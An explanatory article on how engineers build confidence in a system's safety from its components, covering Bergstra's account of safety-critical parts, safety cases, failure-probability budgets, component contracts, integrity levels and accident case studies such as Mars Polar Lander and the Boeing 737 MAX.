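# How confidence in a system's safety is built from confidence in its safety-critical components: supplier trust, formal validation, and test and field data

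## What does confidence in a system rest on when no one can prove the whole system safe?

Safety engineers have to judge machines that are too complex to test or prove safe as a whole. An aircraft or an industrial robot contains parts from many makers and meets more situations than anyone can try out in advance. Engineers therefore pick out the parts whose failure could hurt someone, look for reasons to rely on each of them, and judge the whole machine from what they know of the parts. For example, a company may rely on a brake because its maker has long built good brakes, and on a program because an engineer has proved that its design has a certain property.

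After this work, someone has to decide whether to switch the machine on. Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, analysed that decision for a robotic system with an embedded computer in *Informal Control Code Logic* (2010). He assumed that the operator cannot replace the software if it causes trouble while the robot is running, and that a failure is likely to injure people other than the operator.

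These assumptions rule out how people usually adopt software. Earlier in the same paper, Bergstra gave a rule for ordinary cases, with eleven conditions. A user may reasonably adopt a program if, among other things, its maker is trustworthy, a trusted tester has run it on sample inputs with good results, and a failure would do little damage. The robot's operator cannot meet the condition about damage, so needs better reasons before starting the robot.

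### Which parts are safety-critical

The operator must first know which parts are safety-critical. Identifying them in advance requires a theory, though possibly a modest one, that predicts what the robot will do when a part malfunctions. The alternative is to run the robot repeatedly and observe the injuries until their cause is clear, which Bergstra does not count as testing.

In Bergstra's example, a jumper's parachute is replaced with a device that instantly dissolves in the air. We can work out how fast the jumper would hit the ground from the laws of gravity and air resistance, and we know from common knowledge of the human body what would happen to them. We can therefore know that the parachute matters without anyone having to jump.

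In general, a component is safety-critical within a system if, according to known theory, the system would very plausibly cause serious harm with some other conceivable component in its place. Bergstra also requires that some conceivable version of the component would let the system work without causing that harm. If a robot is so heavy and fast that no software could stop it in time, its software does not meet this second condition, because the fault lies in the robot's design.

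The second condition is harder to check. Most people can imagine a disastrous parachute, but showing that an adequate part exists takes a sound model of how the whole system depends on that part, perhaps with simulations. Bergstra mentions a shortcut for software. An engineer who accepts that a computer is universal, meaning it can in principle carry out any computation, will readily believe that an adequate program exists and only has to be found. Bergstra attributes this belief to general engineering intuition, but the overweight robot shows its limit, because a universal computer does not make the brakes any stronger.

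The same definition applies to programs. A program is safety-critical if the computer that runs it is safety-critical within the robot, if some other program in its place would very probably lead to severe damage, and if some conceivable program would not. An excellent parachute is as safety-critical as a poor one, because the definition concerns a part's role rather than its quality. The resulting list of parts is only as good as the theory behind it. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, notes that systems often violate their safety requirements because a component behaves in a way that nobody anticipated, for instance by overheating its neighbour or straining the power supply. An operator who never thought of the heat would leave that component off the list, so engineers first carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm.

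### Three grounds for confidence

Suppose the operator has the list and decides to start the robot. In Bergstra's account, the operator has to hope for the best but also has some confidence, which is the main justification for the decision. This is mainly confidence that no safety-critical component will make the operation fail. If a component has safety-critical parts of its own, the same reasoning applies to them.

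Bergstra allows this confidence to have different grounds for different parts:

- trust in the producer, for a part that someone else has manufactured;
- a full and formal validation of the part's design in relation to the context in which it will operate;
- new experimental data about the part, which supply what the overall validation still lacks.

Bergstra writes that trust in a producer can rest on past experience with its other products, knowledge of its production process (from the process's reputation or an inspection), and the satisfaction of earlier users. Bergstra also holds that such trust is more plausible the better known the part's intended behaviour is. This seems right, since the buyer and maker then agree on what it means for the part to work.

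If somebody wrote the control software as a sequence of instructions, the operator will prefer to predict its behaviour from a model of how the machine executes it. Bergstra states this preference only for software written this way, and recognises that control software can also come from other methods, such as machine learning.

Tests are more informative when the specification is imprecise or nobody has described exactly how the part connects to the rest of the system. In those cases, they reduce uncertainty about the software's surroundings more than about the software itself. Formal analysis cannot replace these tests, because it can only compare the software and its computer with a written specification. Bergstra therefore separates tests of the computer on its own from tests of the computer inside the robot, which should take place where a failure would hurt no one. Testing the robot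 with a deliberately altered program is also useful. If the robot fails with the altered program and works with the original, the operator has evidence that the program is safety-critical and a reason to test it further. When a delay could do as much damage as a faulty run, a series of successful tests with an informal analysis may be a reasonable basis for going ahead.

Bergstra describes these remarks as "hypothetical psychology rather than logic", and no experiments or accident records support them. They explain why a sensible operator might prefer one basis for confidence in a given part over another, but not how much confidence each basis deserves.

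Decision-makers also rely on trust in the people who argue that a system is safe, which Bergstra's list does not show. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that a decision-maker rarely reconstructs every argument for a system's safety. They distinguish "direct grasp", where the decision-maker can explain and defend a part of the argument, from "warranted deference", where the decision-maker understands what that part is for and has defensible grounds to trust the people who produced it. Their method requires the decision-maker to say which of the two applies and to justify each case of deference. They have worked through the method for a fictional maker of robots that work beside people, but do not yet know whether their tests of understanding are practical and effective. The distinction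 also applies to Bergstra's operator, because an operator who cannot follow a proof has to rely partly on trust in the people who can, even when a component has been formally validated.

### An example robot

In this invented example, a robot carries goods along warehouse aisles where people also walk, and it must stop whenever a person is in its path. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and the chance that a system or component fails when called on to act is its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. The company wants the robot to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, a pfd of at most 0.0001.

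Three parts have to work for the robot to stop. A person detector scans the aisle and sends a signal when it finds someone. The stop controller, a small program, then commands the brake unit, which brings the robot to rest. The company buys the brake unit from a supplier. The company's own engineers have formally verified the stop controller, meaning they have proved that its design meets its specification. The detector is too new to have a history of use, so the company has tested it.

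All three parts are safety-critical by Bergstra's definition. The robot would drive into people if the detector never reported anyone, the controller ignored the signal or the brake did not grip, and an adequate version of each part is easy to imagine. The grounds for confidence also suit the parts. A brake's job is well known, and the controller follows a rule that engineers can state exactly, but nobody can write an exact specification of how a person looks to a sensor when crouching in work clothes behind a pallet. The proof about the controller leaves a gap, though, because it compares the design only with the specification, while Bergstra's second ground also covers the fit between the design and the place where it will work. The company must still decide how much of the 1 in 10,000 allowance each part may use.

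The robot's target is demanding, on the border between the two strictest of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in the international standard IEC 61508. Each level has a range of permitted failure rates for safety functions. In the table that Intertek (2026) reproduces, SIL 3 runs from a pfd of 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, and SIL 4, the strictest level, begins just below 1 in 10,000. Strictly, these ranges are for functions that may sit idle for years, whereas a robot in a busy aisle has to stop often. For frequent demands, IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour. The related standard IEC 61511 permits either measure in that case and, as the Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF point out, gives no guidance on how to choose. The example uses the pfd because the arithmetic is simpler.

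### Why the account ends in confidence

According to Bergstra, logic alone cannot predict that the robot will do no damage. Someone must also have gathered knowledge about the system and its components by other means. The proof about the stop controller concerns a mathematical description, which does not include a loose connector in the actual robot. Bergstra finds it "almost inconceivable" that purely formal reasoning could validly predict what a physical device will do, but leaves open how far knowledge from tests and knowledge from proofs can overlap.

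Rushby reaches a similar conclusion by listing what must be true of a sound system. The requirements must capture what the customer wants, and the assumptions must describe the world correctly. Given those assumptions, the specification must satisfy the requirements and the implementation must satisfy the specification. The last two claims relate documents to one another, and in software, engineers can check much of this by formal proof. No proof can settle the first two, which concern people's intentions and the state of the world. Rushby writes that truth is "an ideal known only to the omniscient" and that the nearest substitute is confidence, a psychological state that must rest on reasons for believing the claims if it is to be rational.

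Engineers set out their reasons for confidence in a system in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when it concerns safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The environment matters because a robot that is safe among trained warehouse staff may be dangerous in a school corridor.

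*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes the structure of such an argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment, such as a test report. Subclaims and side-claims link the evidence to the main claim. Each subclaim helps to support a claim above it, and side-claims state the conditions that a step in the argument needs. For the robot, the main claim might be that it stops for people, with one subclaim for each of the three parts. A side-claim would then be that nothing else in the robot can prevent a stop.

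### A failure rate and a belief about it

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. Doubt is one minus that probability, so an assessor with 95% confidence has 5% doubt.

A pfd is also a probability, so it is easy to confuse with confidence. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a robot's pfd is no higher than one failure to stop in 10,000 demands. The pfd is a property of the robot, while the 95% reflects what that person knows. A better brake could change the pfd, but another month of tests would change only the confidence, because the robot would stay the same.

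Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier paper illustrates the difference with a coin. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is uncertain because of how coins behave (aleatory uncertainty). If nobody knows whether the coin is fair, that ignorance adds more uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty). Aleatory uncertainty applies to software too, because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will make a program fail or when they will arise. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some software experts once thought software reliability was a meaningless idea, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances return. Since failure depends on circumstances, a pfd applies to a program in a particular setting. For example,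 a detector that misses crouching people has a higher pfd in a warehouse where staff often crouch.

The same paper describes a case with the same target as the robot's. In the early 1990s the British authorities had to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which had a software-based primary protection system. The original requirement was a pfd no worse than 1 in 10,000. Nuclear industry experts could not agree that the evidence from the production process, the tests and the analysis of the program supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Later tests under representative conditions supported the weaker figure with high confidence. But Bishop and colleagues point out that it was never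 clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

Those missing numbers can matter more than the pfd itself. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the robot's pfd is no worse than 1 in 10,000, and will say nothing more. What chance of failure should the assessor expect on the next demand? Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case that fits such a statement. With probability 0.95 the pfd is exactly 1 in 10,000, and with probability 0.05 the robot fails every time:

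0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.050095

For a claimed pfd of y and a doubt of x, the result is x + y − xy. Here it is about 1 in 20, some 500 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. The formula assumes that if the claim is wrong, the robot fails on every demand. That is harsh, since few people would expect this of a robot that has passed its tests. If the assessor could show that even a bad robot fails only once in 100 demands, the result would fall to about 6 in 10,000, which still misses the target. Bloomfield and colleagues mention milder assumptions like this but consider them harder to defend. Under the harsh assumption, an assessor who claimed a pfd of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, would need about 99.991% confidence in that claim to meet the target.

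Real judgements show the effect in a milder form. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety function from a public case study. Three were so doubtful that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it reached SIL 2 or better, which means a pfd below 1 in 100, yet their judgements as a whole implied a pfd of 1 in 100, at the edge of that level. The small chance they gave to the system being much worse had pulled the average up. Bloomfield and colleagues' study was small, and they used it mainly to support the lopsided shape of their mathematical model.

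Some critics object that any number for confidence gives a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives one example against this objection and one for it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious but unquantified worries about how the O-ring seals would hold in the cold. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that assessors estimate the remaining doubt only after checking that the argument is logically sound and searching for objections to it.

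## How is a claim about a whole system split into claims about its parts?

The claim that the example robot stops for people has three subclaims, one each for the detector, the controller and the brake. Engineers find subclaims like these by starting from the harm they want to prevent and working back to the parts that could cause it. They then write down what each part has to do, how often it may fail and what it needs from its surroundings.

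### From hazards to component failures

The split starts from a claim about the whole system in its setting, or about the larger service it belongs to. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend setting requirements for a vehicle's service before those for each system and component, because the service may also depend on roadside sensors and cloud computers. The robot's service is moving goods through a warehouse where people work, so the lighting and aisle layout matter too.

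Engineers ask how each of the system's functions could go wrong in different situations and note who might get hurt. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) also uses a warehouse robot as an example, with hazards that include colliding with obstacles, falling down stairs and dropping valuable goods. Each hazard needs its own analysis. For the example robot, one hazard is hitting a person in its path.

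Engineers next look for the component failures that could lead to this hazard. One method is to draw a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and its possible causes branching below. Causes are joined by "and" if they must occur together, and by "or" if any one of them is enough. Engineers can then use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the hazard. The robot has three, each a single failure: the detector misses the person, the controller sends no command, or the brake does not hold.

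In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer takes one component at a time, supposes that it fails in a particular way, and works out the consequences. *From Safety Integrity Level to Assured Reliability and Resilience Level* (Verhulst, de la Vara and colleagues, 2013) describes this search from the components up and the search from the hazards down as meeting in the middle. If a dangerous failure turns up in only one of the two searches, someone has probably overlooked something in the other.

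Real systems have many more cut sets than the robot. In *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues used a computer program to analyse the braking of one wheel of an electric car, where both a friction brake and a motor can slow the wheel. The program found 19 minimal cut sets for a complete loss of braking. Eighteen of these contained two failures, because the friction brake and the motor normally both have to stop working. It found 11 minimal cut sets for braking with the wrong force, and 10 of these contained a single failure, because an error in either device was enough. The second means of braking therefore protects against a complete loss of braking but adds ways for the wheel to brake with the wrong force.

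### Contracts between components

A requirement such as "the brake must stop the robot" is too vague to check, because a brake that stops an empty robot in 2 metres may need much longer for a loaded one. Engineers therefore state what a component does together with the conditions it needs, in a form they call a contract: if the surroundings guarantee A, the component guarantees G. The surroundings include the other components as well as the building and its users. The robot's contracts might look like this:

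| Component | Assumptions (A) | Guarantee (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The lights are on, barriers keep people from stepping out less than 3 metres ahead, and the robot's speed is at most 2 metres per second | Sends a signal within 0.2 seconds of a person entering the path |
| Controller | The detector's signal arrives in the agreed form | Commands the brake within 0.05 seconds of the signal |
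| Brake unit | The floor is dry, the load is at most 500 kilograms, and the speed is at most 2 metres per second | Brings the robot to rest within 2 metres of the command |

At 2 metres per second, the robot travels half a metre while the detector and controller respond, and then up to 2 metres while it brakes. It stops within 2.5 metres, short of a person 3 metres away. At 2.5 metres per second, it would travel about 0.6 metres before braking and then need about 3.1 metres to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. It would hit the person even though no component had broken its contract.

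Someone therefore has to show that each assumption is true, which engineers call discharging it. The detector's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption about the signal, and the warehouse manager can take responsibility for the lights, barriers, floor and loads. But the detector and the brake both depend on the robot's speed, which none of the three components controls. The company could add a speed limiter, which would be a fourth safety-critical component with its own requirement, or fit a motor that cannot drive the robot faster than 2 metres per second on the warehouse's level floor. Either way, the engineers have found that safety depends on limiting the speed, which their original list of parts did not show.

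Two components may also depend on each other. In *Composing Safe Systems?*, Rushby (2011) describes the usual reasoning, in which component A guarantees p if B guarantees q, and B guarantees q if A guarantees p, so together they guarantee both. This reasoning is circular, so it holds only under certain technical conditions. For example, a controller might send a regular signal only if the brake unit acknowledges it, while the brake unit acknowledges only if the controller sends. If neither ever starts, both satisfy their contracts, but no signal passes between them. A common remedy is to require each component to meet its guarantee unconditionally at the first step, and at each later step if the other has met its own guarantee so far.

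For safety, contracts must also cover what happens when a neighbouring component fails. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of software for an aircraft's thrust reverser, which may use data from the engine controller. The software has to check that the data are recent and intact, and respond safely if they are not. Rushby proposes separate assumptions and guarantees for normal and abnormal operation, with failures graded by severity so that a fault in one component does not cause a worse one in the next. The robot's controller could stop the robot whenever the detector stops sending data.

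But that precaution works only if the controller can still run when the detector fails. If the two programs share a computer, a faulty detector program might overwrite the controller's memory or use all the processing time. Engineers call protection against such interference "partitioning". The shared computer or network has to provide it, because nobody can rely on a failed program not to interfere with others.

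Some assumptions are hard to notice. Rushby's 2011 paper describes a way to search for them. Its example is a common safety device in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker raises an alarm if their results differ. The device obviously fails if both processors produce the same wrong result. To find other weaknesses, an engineer gives a model of the design to a program that looks for counterexamples, adds an assumption to exclude each one, and repeats the process until the program finds no more.

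The search ended with four assumptions. One was that the wiring would not deliver two different wrong inputs from which healthy processors happened to compute the same answer. That problem goes away if the checker also compares the inputs. Another was that the wiring would not deliver the same wrong input to both processors. Comparing the processors cannot reveal this fault, so users of the device have to deal with it another way.

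### The claim tree and its missing branches

The company can now set out its argument as a tree of claims:

- Claim: in this warehouse, the robot fails to stop for a person in its path on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.
  - Subclaim: the detector breaks its contract no more often than its share of that allowance permits.
  - Subclaim: the same is true of the controller.
  - Subclaim: the same is true of the brake unit.
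  - Side-claim: the rest of the robot and the warehouse satisfy every assumption in the three contracts.
  - Side-claim: the list of parts and interactions that could prevent a stop is complete.

The side-claim about completeness is the hardest to support. Rushby illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde. In normal operation, its tyres affected the rest of the aircraft through mechanical forces and heat, and engineers derived the tyres' requirements from these connections. But a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings, a connection that existed only when the tyre failed. The same tyre might pose no such danger on another aircraft, so nobody could have found the hazard by studying the tyre alone.

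Rushby concludes that certifying arbitrary components separately is not feasible. The 2001 proposal covers only software functions that share an aircraft computer, where partitioning can limit how they affect one another. Aviation regulators have been cautious for the same reason. In 2011, Rushby noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only complete aircraft and engines. Gleirscher and Kugele surveyed about two decades of work on safety design and argument and found a lack of research on how to split system safety into separate local concerns.

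### Modular safety cases

Large systems change often, and rewriting the whole safety case each time is expensive. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) addresses this problem for aircraft in which many functions share computers and engineers can rearrange the software. It proposes dividing the safety case into modules that match the system's parts as far as possible. Each module has its own claims, argument and evidence, and a description of the context in which they hold.

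A module also needs an interface that lists the claims it supports, the evidence and context it relies on, and any claims that another module must support. For instance, a software module may rely on a sensor's reliability, which the hardware engineers must establish. To join two modules, engineers match the claims one needs with those the other supports, check that their evidence and contexts are consistent, and confirm that each cross-reference leads to something that exists.

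Kelly considers the check for agreement easy to state but hard to carry out. For example, the evidence in one module may rely on two parts failing independently, while a system model in another module shows that one part depends on the other. Once the modules fit together, the engineers record the agreement in a contract between the modules. If the robot company later changes its brake supplier, it can re-examine only the brake module, provided the new module supports the same claims in the same context.

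According to Kelly, a complete safety case needs modules about combined effects and interactions as well as modules for individual parts. In Kelly's example of a three-function system, the argument treats each function separately, which is valid only if the functions are independent. The claim of independence therefore has its own module, where a reviewer can examine the reasons for it.

### Components developed before the system exists

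Suppliers often have to develop a component before they know which system it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a component a safety element out of context. Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that safety requirements come from systems and their uses, so a component without a system can have only assumed requirements. The supplier imagines a typical vehicle, works out what that vehicle would need, and develops the component accordingly.

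The supplier has to pass these assumptions on. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what should come with the component, including assumptions about the final system, such as its timing and its other safety mechanisms, and about the environment, such as electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The list also includes safety analyses and a manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test the component.

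The integrator, the company that builds the final system, then compares the assumptions with the real product. In *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the chip manufacturer Microchip makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them. Suppose the robot's brake supplier assumed a load of 500 kilograms and the integrator wants the robot to carry 600. The integrator must limit the load, obtain evidence that the brake can stop the robot with the heavier load, or choose another brake.

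This check covers only the assumptions that the supplier wrote down. Graydon cites a case study showing that software engineers asked to list the assumptions behind their software do not always name even most of them. If the brake supplier never thought about dust, the manual will not list it as something for the robot company to check. An experienced integrator therefore reads the list and also looks for assumptions missing from it.

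### Dividing the allowance for failure

The company can now divide the robot's allowance of 1 failure in 10,000 demands among the components. It assigns a pfd of 0.00002 to the brake, 0.00001 to the controller and 0.00007 to the detector. The simple, formally verified controller gets the smallest share, and the detector gets the largest because its task is the hardest. Engineers call such a division a failure budget. Since any one failure can prevent a stop, the company adds the shares:

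P(robot fails) ≤ 0.00002 + 0.00001 + 0.00007 = 0.0001

The sum is an upper bound because two component failures on the same demand cause only one missed stop. If each component fails as often as its allowance permits, we would expect the brake to fail on 20 of a million demands, the controller on 10 and the detector on 70. The robot then fails 100 times if these failures all occur on different demands, and fewer times if some coincide. At the extreme, the brake and controller fail only when the detector also fails, and the robot fails 70 times.

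The company does not need to show that the failures are independent, because the total can be smaller than the sum but never larger, however the failures are related. If they were fully independent, the robot's pfd would be 0.0000999977, only slightly below the simpler bound.

The bound requires each figure to be correct for the demands this robot will meet. Suppose damp air can affect both the detector and the brake. The sum is still valid if the two figures already include failures caused by damp. But if the supplier measured the brake's failure rate only in dry warehouses, the figure of 0.00002 may be too low, and so may the total.

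The budget also leaves no room for causes of failure that the company has missed. If an unlisted electrical fault prevented a stop once in 50,000 demands, it would add 0.00002 and raise the bound to 0.00012, above the target. A cautious company would reserve part of the budget for such causes.

### Redundant components

A company that cannot build a good enough detector might install two different ones and stop the robot when either detects a person. The system then fails to detect someone only if both detectors miss them. If the detectors fail independently, the probability of this is the product of their individual miss probabilities, so two detectors that each miss 1 demand in 120 would both miss 1 in 14,400, or about 0.00007. This meets the detector's budget, and a pfd of 1 in 120 is far easier to demonstrate by testing than the budget itself.

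The result now depends on whether the detectors fail independently. If they always miss the same people, the pair misses 1 demand in 120, about 120 times its allowance. If the second detector misses only a tenth of the people the first one misses, the pair fails on 1 demand in 1,200, about 12 times the allowance. This could easily happen if both have trouble detecting a person crouching behind a pallet. Coinciding failures undo the benefit of having components that back each other up, though they do no extra harm in a system that any single failure can defeat.

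Experiments have found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In their work on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues still recommend using different methods as backups for one another, but they advise engineers not to assume independence and to base their estimates of how failures coincide on experimental data where possible.

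### Integrity levels

A budget can assign a piece of software a probability of failure on demand of 0.00001, but that figure is hard to justify. Azevedo and colleagues describe the techniques for quantifying the probability of software failure as immature. Safety standards therefore also use integrity levels, which specify how rigorously developers must work. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. QM, for "quality management", ranks below A and carries no special safety requirements.

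Engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to each hazard according to how severe the harm could be, how often a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well people could control the vehicle if the hazard occurred. They then pass the level down to the component failures in each minimal cut set, a combination of failures that causes the hazard only if all of them occur. If one failure can cause a level D hazard alone, the full level D requirement applies to that failure.

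If two components must both fail to cause a hazard, ISO 26262 allows them to share the safety requirement. Engineers call this ASIL decomposition. Azevedo and colleagues explain the rule as arithmetic, with QM counting as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. The components' levels must add up to at least the level of the hazard. A level D requirement can therefore be split between two components at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM.

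Splitting a claim is attractive mainly because work at a lower safety level usually takes less time and money. Azevedo and colleagues' program found 125 possible ways to assign levels in a model of one wheel's brakes. The electronic brake pedal sends two signals, and the car would lose its brakes if both were lost. Using made-up costs for each level, Azevedo and colleagues found that the cheapest option was to assign level B to the loss of each signal.

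The rule applies only if both components address the same safety goal and have the same safe state, according to Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011). *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2019 paper from the engineering society SAE, adds that the components must be sufficiently independent, and that otherwise each keeps the original level. According to *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, from the consultancy exida, this means that no failure may violate the safety goal by spreading from one component to the other, and no shared cause, such as a fault in a common power supply, may violate it by disabling both.

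Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, consider "requirements decomposition" a more appropriate name than "ASIL decomposition". The name is a useful reminder that engineers must split one safety requirement into two that each achieve the goal before lowering the levels. Putting two level B components side by side does not alone satisfy the rule.

Standards also differ in how much credit they allow for a second component. Graydon notes that under IEC 61508, developers can combine two independent versions of a function at one SIL to reach the next level up. Two SIL 2 functions, for example, make SIL 3. This rule is more cautious than full independence would require, since multiplying the two permitted failure probabilities would give 1 in 10,000 or better, which is around SIL 4. Under ISO 26262, two components at level B can meet a requirement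 two levels higher. The rules do not contradict each other, because the levels in the two standards do not correspond exactly. But Graydon knew of no evidence that the IEC rule is valid wherever developers apply it.

### What an integrity level says about confidence

Engineers use a level such as "SIL 3" to express several things, and the label alone does not show which one they mean. Graydon distinguishes the confidence a system needs because of the harm it could do, the confidence a component needs to play its part, and the confidence the resulting evidence provides. A supplier may have followed every step prescribed for SIL 3 without showing that those steps justify the confidence the robot company needs.

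The level also doesn't express that confidence as a number. Standards set objectives and recommend methods, but assessors still have to judge whether the work is good enough. Graydon mentions anecdotes about developers who shop around for lenient assessors, which would mean that the same level can be backed by evidence of different strength. Levels are even harder to interpret across industries, because each industry's standards may define them differently, along with basic words such as "safety" and "fault".

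Verhulst and colleagues object that a safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a particular system and gives little guidance on choosing components for another. They propose grading components by what their makers can show. At the lower grades, a component works as tested, or has formal evidence that it is free of implementation errors. At the higher grades, it must also reach a safe state after a fault, or keep working despite one. To reach a given SIL, a system would need every component to have at least the corresponding grade, but this alone would not be enough. The scheme directly covers how a component behaves when something goes wrong, which matters for the components connected to it, but Verhulst and colleagues had not yet validated it on real systems.

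Graydon would attach a confidence level to each pair of assumptions and guarantees in a component's contract. The brake supplier would then claim that the brake stops a 500-kilogram robot within 2 metres and state how strongly the evidence supports that claim. Suppliers and integrators would need a common, absolute scale of confidence for that statement to be useful to any buyer. Graydon compared integrity levels, probabilities and several other methods, and found none ideal for every purpose.

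## Can every part meet its requirement and the system still be unsafe?

Suppose the example robot is carrying a tall stack of boxes when a person steps into its path. The detector sends its signal in time, the controller commands the brake, and the robot stops within 2 metres. The boxes slide off the front and hit the person. Every component has met its contract, but none of the contracts covers what happens to the load in a sudden stop.

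Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees cases like this as the main weakness of judging a system by its parts. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system because it depends on how the parts, people and surroundings affect one another. A valve may open reliably on every command, but whether opening it is safe depends on the rest of the plant. More reliable parts prevent accidents in which a part fails, but not those in which parts that all work as specified combine dangerously.

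Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account of one such accident. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the software disabled it unless the wheels were turning. They assumed that the wheels would always be turning when the aircraft was on the ground. When an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993, it slid on the water and its wheels did not turn. The software disabled reverse thrust, as its requirement specified, and the aircraft overran the runway.

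### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the main contractor. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct what happened. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as software that shut down the descent engines too early. The review board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt about this one.

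Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the movement could produce a false signal, typically lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so it would always record a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more as a touchdown.

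At 40 metres, the software began to act on this information. It first checked for faulty sensors by looking for any already signalling contact. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed the check, but the software still held the touchdown it had recorded earlier. The software would have shut down the engines immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

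The sensors could detect contact, and engineers knew that they gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded. The software met its written requirements. But the system requirements also barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, and whoever wrote the software requirements left out this restriction. Leveson cites the loss as an accident in which the legs and the software both worked as specified, while JPL's board calls it a software error. The two descriptions differ on which document defines what the software should do.

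The failed assumption was that ignoring the sensors above 40 metres would remove any effect of false signals. It was the systems engineers' job to check this by combining what the separate teams knew. A test in June 1997 revealed the false signals, and the programmers reviewed their code two weeks later without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring and pressed on the footpads to check the signal, but did not unfold the legs again.

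JPL had another chance to find the flaw. After losing a different Mars spacecraft in September 1999, it asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. Their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal, but they had no concerns about it after Lockheed Martin described the software and its tests. Engineers discovered the flaw only after the lander was lost. While testing the next lander, one of them pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

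### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

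On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

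MCAS responded to the readings as Boeing had designed it to. A sensor had failed, so not every part worked, but designers expect sensors to fail occasionally. Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with the consequences. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found in its final report on the Lion Air accident that Boeing had assumed crews would respond correctly within 3 seconds. Boeing therefore rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

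That rating determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. For a "major" failure, the rules did not require a fault tree or a failure mode and effects analysis. They also allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor, and KNKT found that this reliance "met all certification requirements". KNKT concluded that a failure mode and effects analysis could have identified this weakness and its effect on the crew. The assumption about pilots had therefore removed the requirement for an analysis that might have given Boeing reason to doubt it.

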